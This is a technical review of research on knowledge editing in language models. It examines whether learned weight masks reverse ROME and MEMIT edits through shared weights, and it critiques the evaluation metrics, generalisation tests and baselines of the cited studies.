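This result is a precedent for a shared mask, although the facts involved were not edits. But the mask may have affected whatever GPT-2 uses to complete short statements of the form "A house is a", since all these prompts share that form. CounterFact prompts are also short statements with a missing object, so a mask that reverses edits might disrupt the completion of such statements in general. It therefore needs to be tested on unedited facts.

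Bayazit and colleagues also checked whether training could bring the deleted knowledge back. They removed a mask's weights from GPT-2 Small and then trained it to answer multiple-choice questions, including 363 that drew on the deleted facts. Training only a new output layer couldn't make up for the deletion. Accuracy on those questions was 14.4 points lower than for the intact model, compared with 3.2 points lower after random deletion. Retraining the whole model restored much of the ability, leaving accuracy 3.6 points lower than for the intact model.

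### Checking against a known location

None of these experiments can confirm that a mask found the right weights, because nobody knows which weights store a fact a model learned in training. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this by storing new information in weights they had chosen. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they started from a fresh copy of the model, picked a random 1% of its MLP neurons, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorized the sentence. A neuron's outgoing weights form one column of the second MLP matrix, the one ROME edits.

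They then asked five methods to find the neurons. Each method gives every neuron a score for its importance to the sentence and selects the highest-scoring ones in each layer:

- Activations uses the size of the neuron's activation multiplied by the length of its column of outgoing weights.
- Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the neurons' activations go from zero to their actual values.
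- Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning and learn a mask over the neurons. Hard Concrete is a close relative of the procedure that Csordás and colleagues used.

The table gives the percentage of the altered neurons that each method found when it could select 1% of the neurons in each layer.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
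| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 39.9 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 4.1 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Learned masks clearly outperformed scores computed one neuron at a time. This makes sense if several neurons can compensate for each other, since switching off any one of them then changes little. Even so, the best method missed about 70% of the altered neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about half when it could select 5% of the neurons in each layer. Some of these misses may not be errors, because the benchmark counts every neuron that training could change, even if the sentence didn't come to depend on that neuron's changed weights.

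Researchers are in a better position with knowledge edits because they can subtract the original matrix from the edited one to see exactly what changed, but they don't know which changes matter. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that a mask identifies one set of weights that works, but not necessarily every weight an edit relies on.

The second test used passages that the models had memorized during their original training, such as poems, licences and contact details. Here a neuron counts as shared if switching it off to suppress one passage also damages others. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model get an average of 57.7% of the target passage's tokens wrong. But all five methods also damaged other memorized passages, so none of them found neurons specific to a single passage.

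This may not carry over to single facts. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) argues that a memorized paragraph, unlike a single fact, has no one location in the model and depends on many triggers tied to the model's general language abilities. Neurons that several paragraphs share may well support those general abilities. A fact like "Marie Curie discovered radium" has a one-token answer and could depend on a smaller set of neurons.

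### Where a fact seems to be and where a change works

Finding the weights that matter for a fact is also a different problem from finding the best weights to change. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predicted whether edits would succeed. At ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were even slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). They then asked whether knowing a fact's location might help when the aim is to erase or strengthen the fact instead of replacing it.

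They tried five versions of the editing task, which included installing a false object, lowering the probability of the true object, raising it, and making the model give the true object even with noise added to the subject. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. After accounting for which layer was edited, tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in editing success. Tracing helped most in the task with the noisy subject, which closely copies the tracing procedure, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

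They suggest this happens because information about a subject builds up gradually over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because swapping a model's layers around usually breaks it.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which parts of a model to update, and reports that its own method does better than static localization, even for MEMIT. If this result holds up, the choice of location matters for editing, but that wouldn't show that causal tracing is a good way to choose it.

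Chang and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same findings. An edit can write anything into a matrix, so it can succeed in a place that had nothing to do with the original fact. Switching neurons off allows much less freedom, so they argue that a deletion only works if it switches off neurons the model was using to recall the fact. On this view, a mask is better evidence of where a fact is located than a successful edit is.

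The argument is convincing for a few hundred neurons chosen by their scores. It is less convincing for a mask with millions of separately trained entries, because training a mask can produce useful behaviour even in a network with random weights. Such a mask could restore "radium" for the edits in its training set through some indirect combination of deletions. Training can't tailor that combination to edits outside the training set, so the results on those edits are the main evidence.

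## One mask trained on thousands of edits

Holmov and colleagues trained masks on knowledge edits in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model and editing method, they looked for a single set of positions whose deletion restores the original object for as many edits as possible. A mask can't be shared across models because positions in one model's matrix don't correspond to positions in another's.

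### The training procedure

For ROME, they made each edit separately in a fresh copy of the model. This gave them thousands of edited matrices that differ only in their updates. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a training fact, say the Curie edit, and put its edited matrix into the model in place of the original one.
2. Multiply that matrix, entry by entry, by the mask, which is the same for every fact.
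3. Run the model on the prompt and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the mask to reduce the loss, leaving all the model's weights as they are, including the edited ones.

The loss has three terms, two of which apply only when the mask misses a target. The restoration term penalizes the mask when the original object's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, leads the new object's by less than 3.0. In the Curie edit, a lead of 3.0 makes radium about 20 times as probable as krypton, and a larger lead doesn't reduce the penalty further. The sparsity term penalizes the mask only for deleting more than 10% of the weights, so if a mask deletes 8%, deleting fewer doesn't lower this term. The resulting mask therefore needn't be the smallest one that works, and some of its positions may be unnecessary.

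The third term, which has a weight of 3.26 in the loss, is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It keeps the masked model's predictions close to the unedited model's. Holmov and colleagues soften both distributions before comparing them by dividing the scores by a temperature that rises from 1.64 to 4.30 during training. A token that is normally 20 times as probable as another is about six times as probable at the first temperature and twice as probable at the second, so unlikely tokens count for more in the comparison later in training.

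During training the mask entries are fractions. Each weight has an adjustable parameter θ, and its mask entry is σ(θ/τ), where τ is a second temperature that starts at 6.0 and falls. The parameters start around 0.85, to favour keeping weights. At τ = 6 this gives an entry of 0.54, so the first masks roughly halve every weight in the matrix. At τ = 0.3 the same parameter would give 0.94. As τ falls, most entries move towards zero or one, so the final rounding changes the mask less.

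After 300 passes through the training facts, every mask entry above a threshold becomes one and the rest become zero. Holmov and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 XL, 0.85 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for LLaMA-3.2 as a compromise between reversing more edits and deleting fewer weights. In LLaMA-3.2, the final mask therefore deletes even weights that training had kept at 88% of their strength. This rounding probably explains why the finished masks delete between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights, when the limit during training was 10%.

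These shares are small percentages of large matrices. In GPT-2 XL, 4.5% of the edited matrix is about 460,000 of its ten million weights. If edits share a critical subset of that size, it is small only relative to the whole matrix.

### The training edits

All the edits come from CounterFact. The ten relations include a person's native language and an artist's genre.

| Training data | ROME | MEMIT |
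|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Facts edited in each copy of the model | 1 | 1,000 |
| Relations | 10 | 10 |
| Different subjects | 2,986 | 1,000 |
| Different original objects | 236 | 174 |
| Different pairs of original and new object | 1,284 | 564 |

Almost every fact has its own subject, but the objects repeat. In the ROME set, each original object appears in about 13 facts on average. A mask could reduce the training loss somewhat by making a few common answers, such as "French", more probable in general, without undoing anything specific to an edit. The GPT-2 XL mask is large enough to do this, because it has more than 3,000 entries for every training fact.

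In the MEMIT experiment, all the training facts share one edited matrix, in the last edited layer. MEMIT edits layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL and layers 4 to 8 in LLaMA-3.2. In both models, the updates in the first four of these layers stay in place.

This makes it hard to interpret the MEMIT mask as simply deleting the edit. If each of the five layers supplied its planned share, removing the entire update from the last one would still leave four fifths of the push towards the new object. In practice the last layer makes up any shortfall from the others, so its share may be larger. Even so, a mask that reverses most of the edits from this one layer probably does more than remove MEMIT's update there. It may also delete original weights whose absence offsets the changes made in earlier layers. Holmov and colleagues describe the mask's effect on the edited MLP as counterbalancing the edit.

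### How many training edits the masks reverse

Before masking, the reversal success rate (RSR) is close to zero because the edited model prefers the new object nearly every time. The mask raises it to between 82% and 90% on the training edits, depending on the model and the editing method. Holmov and colleagues ran the experiment with both ROME's separate matrices and MEMIT's merged one, so the result doesn't depend on all the training facts sharing an update.

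These scores may be higher than a perfect reversal would give. In Meng and colleagues' tests, unedited GPT-2 XL already rated the new object more likely than the original on 22.2% of CounterFact prompts, so a mask that restored the model exactly would have an RSR of about 78%. That figure would be higher here if the models recall the ten relations in this experiment more accurately than average, which they may. But the restoration term rewards the original object on every training fact, including any that the unedited model got wrong. Some of the success on training facts could therefore come from new facts learned during mask training and stored in the choice of which weights to delete.

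The KL term works against this because it pulls the model back towards its old predictions, right or wrong. For the same reason, a useful second measure is top-1 overlap, which is how often the masked model's most likely next token matches the unedited model's.

### What happens to ordinary text

Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, measures how well the model still predicts text unrelated to the edits. The mask's effect on perplexity varies a good deal.

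| Method and model | Before editing | After editing | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 17.90 | close to 17.80 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |

With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask removes about 70% of the increase in perplexity the edits caused. This looks like good evidence that the mask undoes the damage along with the edit. With MEMIT on LLaMA-3.2, the edits raised perplexity by 14%, and the mask raises it further, to 32% above the original value, so the masked model predicts ordinary text less well than the edited model did.

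The ROME average also needs careful reading, because a few edits wreck the model. Holmov and colleagues list five such cases. In one, masking reduced perplexity from 21.8 million to 55. In the other four, it reduced perplexity from between about 750 and 1,200 to between 31 and 35. The first case can't be included in the table's average, since it alone would raise the mean over the 1,700 test edits to nearly 13,000. The milder collapses could account for most of the rise. If one edit in 40 raised perplexity to 1,000 and the others left it at 17.8, the mean would be about 42. The mask would then be repairing a few broken models while making the typical edited model somewhat worse, much as it does in LLaMA-3.2. Median perplexities before and after masking would show whether this is the case.

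The mask should be expected to do some damage, since it deletes original weights together with the updates. When an edit has done a lot of harm, the benefit of removing it outweighs this damage. A MEMIT edit of LLaMA-3.2 does little harm, so the damage from the mask is noticeable. The MEMIT mask on GPT-2 XL is the exception, because it deletes several per cent of a matrix yet leaves perplexity almost unchanged.

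### From one mask to a common mechanism

The strongest version of Holmov and colleagues' argument for shared weights rests on the mask's success with edits outside its training set. The mask sets the same positions, around a tenth of the matrix, to zero every time, whichever fact was edited. Yet it reverses over 70% of held-out edits, across facts about languages, musical genres and other unrelated matters. If each edit relied on its own weights, the mask could reverse an edit only if it happened to include those weights, and it would miss most held-out edits. Most edits must therefore need something at the masked positions. When the mask is in place before editing, ROME's success rate at inserting new facts also falls from 98% to 38%.

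They also conclude that edits suppress old facts without erasing them, because deleting weights adds no information about what Marie Curie discovered. Both conclusions depend on the held-out edits, since a mask this large could be fitted to its training facts and the training results alone can't support them.

Even there, finding one set of deletions that works on most edits doesn't show that most edits need something at those positions. Several different sets might work equally well, and training doesn't specifically select weights that every successful reversal must remove. There is also evidence that edits can be told apart. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained gates on the main components of an edited matrix and could undo chosen edits while largely preserving others, at least when the matrix held a moderate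 number of edits. This is compatible with edits sharing some weights, but not with them depending on exactly the same weights in the same way.

Holmov and colleagues limit their claim to ROME and MEMIT. They leave AlphaEdit to future work. They also exclude meta-learned editors, which train a second network to produce the weight changes, because that training takes a lot of compute. Such editors don't use ROME's formula and might change how a model retrieves facts in some other way.

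### Another group runs the method

The paper appeared in Findings of ACL in July 2026 with the same main results as the preprint, but with the first author's name spelled differently (Kholmovaia). The code is public, and a group in Singapore (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) has since used its configuration in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. They trained masks on 1,000 edits and tested them on 1,000 others, in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They covered MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three further methods (PRUNE, RECT and CoME), but not ROME.

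The masks restored the unedited model's top prediction on an average of 73% of held-out edits, ranging from 62% (MEMIT on Llama 3) to 83% (CoME on GPT-2 XL). When Baser and colleagues trained a mask on one editing method and applied it to the others, the average was still 70%. The basic result therefore holds when other researchers test it, and it extends to AlphaEdit.

All five methods use MEMIT's procedure for computing keys and values and edit the same layers, so the extension is narrower than the number of methods might suggest. They differ in what they do with the update afterwards. RECT, for example, keeps only the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weight. The mask works at least as well on RECT as on MEMIT in all three models, so it doesn't depend on the relatively small changes that RECT discards.

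Baser and colleagues also applied the masks to unedited models, which helps show whether the masked positions matter only for edits. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct.

| Model | No mask | MEMIT mask | AlphaEdit mask | RECT mask | PRUNE mask | CoME mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.7 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-J | 33.0 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
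| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 51.6 | 52.7 | 48.9 |

GPT-2 XL loses over 40% of its correct answers with most of the masks and about 80% with the PRUNE mask, so the deleted weights clearly help with ordinary recall in that model. The masks do little harm in Llama 3, which fits the idea that the deleted weights matter mainly for edits. GPT-J's losses fall between the two, though they nearly vanish under a stricter rule that counts only continuations beginning with the reference answer. In nearly every case, the mask makes the model worse at factual prompts or leaves it about the same, so a general improvement on such prompts cannot explain the reversals.

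The stricter rule shows a limit of top-1 overlap as a measure of recovered facts. Unedited GPT-2 XL begins its continuation with the reference answer on only 14.6% of prompts, and Llama 3 does so on 29.1%. On many of the others, the most likely next token is probably a word like "the". A masked model that returns to predicting "the" counts as a success, even though this doesn't show whether it still has the fact. A top-1 overlap of 79% in GPT-2 XL therefore shows that the model has mostly returned to its old behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence of how many facts the model has recovered.

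The study mainly tested an alternative to the mask. Baser and colleagues trained a prefix of 16 artificial input vectors to place before the prompt, leaving all the edited model's weights unchanged. One prefix, shared by all the facts for a given model and editing method, restored the top prediction on 80% of held-out edits, compared with 73% for the mask. In MEMIT-edited models, the prefix changes the keys that reach the edited matrices, which shrinks the updates' contribution by 64% to 87%. The shrinkage was about the same whether or not a fact was restored, so it can't fully explain why the prefix works.

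The prefix recovers the old answers with the edit still fully in place, which supports the view that edits suppress old facts without erasing them. But it is a problem for the claim about shared weights, because it shows that a single remedy can work on most edits without selecting any positions in the matrix. The success of a single mask therefore doesn't by itself show that the edits share the positions it deletes.

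## How generalisation to unseen facts is measured

A mask's success on new facts is stronger evidence of generalisation when those facts differ more from the training facts. A test fact may differ only in its subject, or also in its relation, objects or wording. The edit can also be in a different layer or come from a different editing method. The table lists these possibilities with the tests that researchers have reported.

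| What is new in the test | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Holmov and colleagues, all six pairs of model and method | RSR 68–82% |
| Subject and relation | Holmov and colleagues, ROME on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2 | RSR 77% and 59% |
| Objects absent from training | none | – |
| Wording of the prompt | none | – |
| Edited layer | none | – |
| Editing method | Baser and colleagues, MEMIT and four related methods | top-1 overlap 70% on average |

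Hidden units don't correspond across layers, so a failure in another layer would be weak evidence against sharing within one layer. The missing tests on objects and wording matter more.

### Held-out edits

The table gives percentages for held-out edits (1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT). The "no mask" columns give results for the edited models before masking, and each "fall" is the difference from the training score in percentage points.

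| Method and model | RSR, no mask | RSR, masked | Fall | Top-1, no mask | Top-1, masked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 0.2 | 82 | 1 | 1.0 | 77 | 1 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 0.0 | 79 | 11 | 0.5 | 72 | 3 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 1.7 | 68 | 19 | 3.1 | 66 | 11 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 7.2 | 74 | 8 | 14.4 | 78 | 3 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 0.2 | 78 | 9 | 0.6 | 65 | 2 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 18 | 0.3 | 60 | 7 |

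The masks reverse most held-out edits in every case. In MEMIT-edited GPT-2 XL, 7.2% of the facts favour the original object without a mask, so the mask accounts for roughly 67 of the 74 percentage points. RSR is also high across relations. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it is between about 75% and 90% in each of the ten relations, and for MEMIT it is above 70% in most of them.

RSR falls more from training to held-out edits in models with larger edited matrices. For ROME, it falls by 1 point in GPT-2 XL, 11 in LLaMA-3.2 and 19 in Qwen2.5. The edited matrix in LLaMA-3.2 has about two and a half times as many weights as the one in GPT-2 XL, and the one in Qwen2.5 has more than six times as many. This looks like overfitting, because a larger mask has more entries to fit to individual training facts, but three models can't establish a trend. Top-1 overlap falls less than RSR in every pair except ROME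 on GPT-2 XL, where both fall by a point. The return to the model's old behaviour therefore seems to carry over better than the extra preference for the training facts' own answers, which seems to be most of what is lost.

### What the held-out facts share with the training facts

A held-out fact has a new subject, but much of the rest also appears in the training facts. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact's prompts from hand-written templates for each relation, so the test prompts reuse the training prompts' wording with different subjects. The objects also repeat. The 3,000 ROME training facts have 236 distinct original objects, and the 1,700 test facts have 204.

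Holmov and colleagues don't report how many objects the training and test sets share, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The training set has 3,000 facts and the test set has 1,700, yet the training set has only 32 more distinct original objects, or one for every 40 extra facts. If both sets are random samples from the same ten relations, at most about one test fact in 40 has an original object that never occurs in training. The same calculation works for pairs of original and new object, such as French replaced by English. The training set has 1,284 distinct pairs and the test set has 866, a difference of about one pair for every three extra facts. So around two thirds of the test facts probably have exactly the same pair as some training fact.

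This repetition could help a mask considerably. Every edit that replaces French with English has to shift the model's output in much the same direction, so the value changes of these edits are probably large in similar rows. A mask that picked out those rows during training could reverse the same replacement for a speaker who was not in the training facts. This would be real generalization across subjects, because the subject determines the key and hence the columns where an update is large. But the selected weights might be specific to replacing French with English rather than to editing in general. Only a test with new objects can distinguish these possibilities, and random sampling from the same relations provides almost no new objects.

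### What would chance give?

A mask that deletes weights at random is the weakest baseline. Holmov and colleagues don't report results for one, but it would probably score far below 68%, because deleting a random tenth of the weights removes only about a tenth of the average value change.

A harder standard is a masked model that has lost the edit without recovering the original fact. Suppose this model ignores the subject and rates common answers above rare ones. Its RSR then depends on how the dataset chooses the new objects. Meng and colleagues drew them from a weighted sample of the answers to the same relation, so common answers appear often as both original and new objects. If no answer dominates, the model scores about 50%.

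A model that ignores the subject can score higher if one answer dominates. Suppose French is the original object in 60% of a relation's facts, and the rest are spread over many languages. A model that always prefers French gets that 60% right. In the other 40% of facts, French is the new object about 60% of the time, and the model gets all of those wrong (24% of the total). Neither object is French in the remaining 16%, where guessing gets half right. The total is 60 + 8 = 68%, which happens to equal the held-out score for ROME on Qwen2.5. The real distribution may be much less lopsided, but without measuring this baseline, nobody can tell how much of an RSR of 68% reflects knowledge of the subjects.

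A model can strongly prefer certain answers regardless of the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on questions from ZsRE, another common editing dataset. They gave the model the earlier tokens of each reference answer and scored its prediction of the next one. It got 40.6% of tokens right on questions where its own answer agreed with the dataset, and 37.6% right where its answer disagreed. Much of this accuracy comes from tokens that usually follow each other within an answer. That effect matters less in CounterFact, where nearly all objects are single tokens, but the preference for common answers remains.

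A perfect reversal would score the same as the unedited model. For GPT-2 XL, that score is about 78% across all of CounterFact's relations, but perhaps closer to 90% for the ten relations used here. When Holmov and colleagues removed whole columns of the edited matrix instead of training a mask, RSR reached 90% only after they had removed 90 to 100% of the weights. In one version of that experiment they put the original weights back, so at 100% the result is the unedited model. The ROME mask's 82% on GPT-2 XL is a little short of full reversal if the unedited model scores near 90%, but above it if the unedited model scores 78%.

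### Ten unseen relations

In the most demanding test, Holmov and colleagues applied the masks, without further training, to 1,000 ROME edits from ten CounterFact relations that were not in the masks' training data. RSR was 77% on GPT-2 XL, 5 points below the held-out score, and 59% on LLaMA-3.2, 20 points below. They take both results as support for a mechanism common to all edits.

The GPT-2 XL result is good evidence that the mask isn't specific to its ten training relations. The LLaMA-3.2 result is more ambiguous. With 1,000 edits, sampling error is about 3 points either way, so the drop is real, and some of what the mask deletes must be specific to the training relations or their objects. The score of 59% is also not far above the 50% that a model ignoring the subject would get. Without a mask, edited LLaMA-3.2 almost never prefers the original object, so the mask clearly weakens the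 edits, but this score is little evidence that the original facts come back. Top-1 overlap would help to show whether they do, but Holmov and colleagues report only RSR for this test, and they don't report it for Qwen2.5 or MEMIT.

Testing on new relations doesn't guarantee new objects either. CounterFact's 34 relations have about 60 objects each, but the dataset has only 749 distinct objects, so the average object belongs to two or three relations. For example, English can be an object in both the relation for a person's native language and the one for languages a person speaks. Some of the success on unseen relations may therefore come from familiar objects.

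### New wording

CounterFact already includes paraphrases, so testing the mask on new wording would need no new data. There is some reason to expect the mask to pass, because ROME's edit acts at the last token of the subject, which later words can't affect. Rewording the text after the subject therefore leaves the key unchanged, and the mask removes exactly the same amount from the edited matrix's output at that token. However, changing the words before the subject does change the key, and later layers may respond differently to a reworded question.

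Context can also expose effects that the standard prompts miss. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, placed the edited statement before CounterFact's prompts about neighbouring subjects. On the ordinary prompts, ROME seemed almost harmless in GPT-2 XL, which preferred the correct object 78% of the time before an edit and 76% after. With this false statement in front, the score fell to 52% for the unedited model and 14% for the edited one. A mask that reverses an edit on the original prompt might also leave effects that appear only when the surrounding text mentions the edited subject, but nobody has tested for them.

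### A thousand facts in one matrix

The 1,000 MEMIT test facts share one edited matrix in the masked layer, as the training facts do, so Holmov and colleagues tested a single masked model with 1,000 prompts. The results measure that model precisely, but they don't show how much the results would differ for another edited model.

The facts in a batch can succeed or fail together, because an update that happened to be unusually easy to counteract would raise the score for many of them at once. The usual margin of error for 1,000 independent trials, about 3 points, therefore doesn't cover how the mask's score might change on another batch. Measuring that would require several test batches. Baser and colleagues' replication partly addresses this, since the masks worked on most held-out edits in all 15 pairs of model and method, but it doesn't measure how much a given mask's score varies from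 batch to batch.

### When neither object is likely

A more basic weakness of RSR is that it compares two probabilities regardless of how large they are. Youssef and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to complete "Last Comic Standing was released on" with "MTV", although the programme's network is NBC. The unedited model doesn't answer "NBC" either, but continues with "DVD in the US on". Suppose a masked model gives "DVD" a probability of 30%, "NBC" 0.02% and "MTV" 0.01%. Under RSR this is a successful reversal because "NBC" is more likely than "MTV", although the model is very unlikely to produce either. It would still be a success if the most likely token were gibberish.

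Top-1 overlap also checks what the model would output, by testing whether its first choice matches the unedited model's, which was "DVD" in this example. The gibberish case therefore fails, and a return to "DVD" passes. If the mask made "NBC" the first choice, top-1 overlap would count that as a failure, even though "NBC" would be a better answer than "DVD".

The score also compares only one token, which can produce false matches and false mismatches. Youssef and colleagues, who use the same kind of score for a different way of undoing edits, give examples of both. After reversal, Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Jets", where the unedited model had "for the New York Mets". The score would count this as agreement because the first word is the same. GPT-2 XL called David Beckham a "footballer" where it had previously called him a "soccer player", which would count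 as a mismatch even though the meaning is nearly the same.

The two measures can disagree about the same edit. For MEMIT on LLaMA-3.2, RSR is 78% and top-1 overlap is 65%, so in at least 13% of the edits the original object overtakes the new one without the model returning to its old first choice. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's top-1 overlap is higher than its RSR, so top-1 overlap counts some edits as restored even though the new object is still ahead of the original. Holmov and colleagues don't report how many edits pass both tests. For MEMIT on Qwen2.5, where RSR is 70% and top-1 overlap is 60%, between 30% and 60% of edits could pass both.

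Other researchers have criticized comparisons of two candidates for similar reasons. Liu and colleagues call them "overly permissive", since a model's predictions can shift a great deal before one particular alternative overtakes the reference answer. They also found that Llama 3's own answers agreed with ZsRE's on only about a third of the questions, so the dataset's answer is often a poor proxy for the model's original answer. They and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues recommend comparing the two models' full probability distributions. Holmov and colleagues do this for GPT-2 XL and find that, for most edits, masking brings the distribution closer to the unedited model's. Getting closer is a modest requirement, given how far the edit had moved the distribution. Scoring the text a model generates would be stricter than comparing two probabilities. Park and colleagues score generated text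 when they test edits, because an edit matters in practice only if it appears in the model's answers. The same reasoning applies to reversals.

### Tiny probabilities in LLaMA-3.2

Holmov and colleagues also report the objects' mean probabilities over 1,000 facts. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the unedited model gives the original object a probability of 0.045, and the edited model gives the new object 0.87. For LLaMA-3.2, the figures are about 0.000025 and 0.0002. They describe the LLaMA-3.2 result as the same pattern at lower absolute values.

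The LLaMA-3.2 values are hard to believe as measures of confidence. If they were correct, a newer and larger model would assign the right answer about 1,800 times less probability than GPT-2 XL does, and an edited model would almost never output the object the edit installed. Holmov and colleagues don't explain how they computed the values. One possible cause is that LLaMA's tokenizer uses different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Code that looks up the wrong token would return a tiny probability even if the model predicts the right answer.

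If RSR relies on the same lookup, the LLaMA-3.2 scores compare two tokens that the model hardly ever produces. The error wouldn't affect top-1 overlap, which doesn't involve looking up either object. Top-1 overlap rises from below 1% to 72% for ROME and 65% for MEMIT, which is enough to show that the masks largely restore LLaMA-3.2's old behaviour on held-out edits. There is no top-1 overlap result to support the 59% on unseen relations.

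### Choosing the threshold

Holmov and colleagues don't say which edits they used to measure RSR when choosing each model's rounding threshold. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, which researchers normally use for such choices, so the test scores may have influenced the thresholds. Any inflation of the test scores is probably small, because a single threshold per model can't encode 1,700 facts. It would still make the models harder to compare, because a different threshold gives a mask that deletes more or fewer weights.

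In their work on reading the new object out of an edited matrix, Youssef and colleagues kept 100 matrices for validation, repeated the training with five random seeds and tested on 11 unseen relations. Holmov and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between training runs. The difference between 82% for ROME on GPT-2 XL and 79% on LLaMA-3.2 could therefore be due to chance in a single run, though chance is less likely to explain a fall of 20 points on unseen relations.

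## What the mask removes and whether new edits need those weights

Holmov and colleagues compared the learned mask with simpler ways of choosing which weights to delete that need no training. One deletes the weights that the edit changed most, and another deletes the largest weights in the edited matrix. Others delete whole dimensions of the matrix, chosen by their norm or by average activations in the MLP. The table gives the share of the edited matrix that each approach must delete to reverse about 90% of edits.

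| What is deleted | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with the largest updates | 30% | 30% |
| Largest weights in the edited matrix | about 40% | about 50% |
| Whole dimensions | 90–100% | 90–100% |

They conclude that training finds more precise targets, since the learned mask does as well or better with less than 10% of the weights. This slightly overstates the result, because the ROME masks for these two models delete 10.0% of the weights and reverse 82% and 79% of held-out edits, short of 90%.

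It would be fairer to compare the methods at the mask's own budget of 10%. Reversal rises almost in proportion to the share of whole dimensions deleted, so deleting 10% of them should reverse only about 10% of edits. Deleting the largest updates probably reverses many more. If C = I and the entries of the value change and the key follow normal distributions, the largest 10% of the entries in a ROME update supply about two thirds of the value change, and the largest 30% supply about 93%. Losing two thirds of the change towards krypton may often be enough to bring radium back, so the learned mask's advantage at 10% could be modest.

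Unlike the learned mask, ranking weights by their updates requires the original matrix, and anyone who has that can simply restore it. The ranking also presumably changes with every edit, whereas the learned mask always deletes the same positions. The 30% figure therefore shows how concentrated a single edit is, but doesn't show whether edits share positions. A closer comparison would average the update sizes over the training edits, then delete the 10% of positions with the largest averages in every held-out edit. If this worked as well as the learned mask, the transfer between edits would come from large updates at the same positions. Holmov and colleagues don't report such a test.

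### Zeroing a weight or restoring it

Holmov and colleagues ran two versions of each untrained method, one that sets the chosen weights to zero and one that restores their original values. Restoring a weight removes only the update, while zeroing it also removes the original weight's contribution.

Zeroing the largest weights in the edited matrix was far more effective at reversing edits than restoring them to their pre-edit values. Most of these weights were probably large before the edit, so restoring them changes little. Zeroing them must reverse many edits by removing what the original weights contributed. This makes sense because ROME searches for an output vector that, as a whole, makes the model produce "krypton", and the original weights supply part of that vector. Without enough of that part, the model may no longer produce "krypton" even if most of the update remains, and other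 layers can then bring back "radium".

The learned mask could work the same way, because it always sets weights to zero. Restoring the original values at the masked positions would show how much of the reversal comes from removing the update. If 82% of edits were still reversed, the edits would clearly depend on the masked updates, whereas if hardly any were, the mask would be reversing edits by removing the original weights. Holmov and colleagues tried restoration only with the untrained methods.

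### Where the masked weights are

In GPT-2 XL, the mask removes weights throughout the matrix, but far more from some output dimensions than from others. An output dimension is a row of the matrix in the notation used here (Holmov and colleagues call it a column). Dimension 214 loses 74.6% of its weights, and four others lose more than 40%. In LLaMA-3.2, the most heavily masked dimension, 1659, loses 62.0%. A random mask of the same size would remove roughly 9% to 11% of the weights in every row of GPT-2 XL's matrix, so this concentration isn't due to chance.

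However, these rows contain few of the weights that the mask deletes. Each row in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 weights, and the five most heavily masked rows lose at most about 24,000 in total, while the whole mask deletes about a million. The other 98% of the deletions are in rows that mostly keep over 90% of their weights. Holmov and colleagues take the concentration as a sign that the mask targets specific pathways that edits depend on. Activations in the five dimensions do return towards their unedited values after masking, but that doesn't show that these dimensions cause the reversal. Applying the mask to only those five rows, and then to only the other rows, would show which part matters.

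They also report that only 18% of the masked weights coincide with high-magnitude ROME updates, but they don't define "high-magnitude", and the figure's meaning depends on the definition. If it means the largest 10% of updates, a random mask would score 10%, so the learned mask includes large updates almost twice as often as chance. If it means the largest 30%, a random mask would score 30%, so the learned mask includes them less often than chance.

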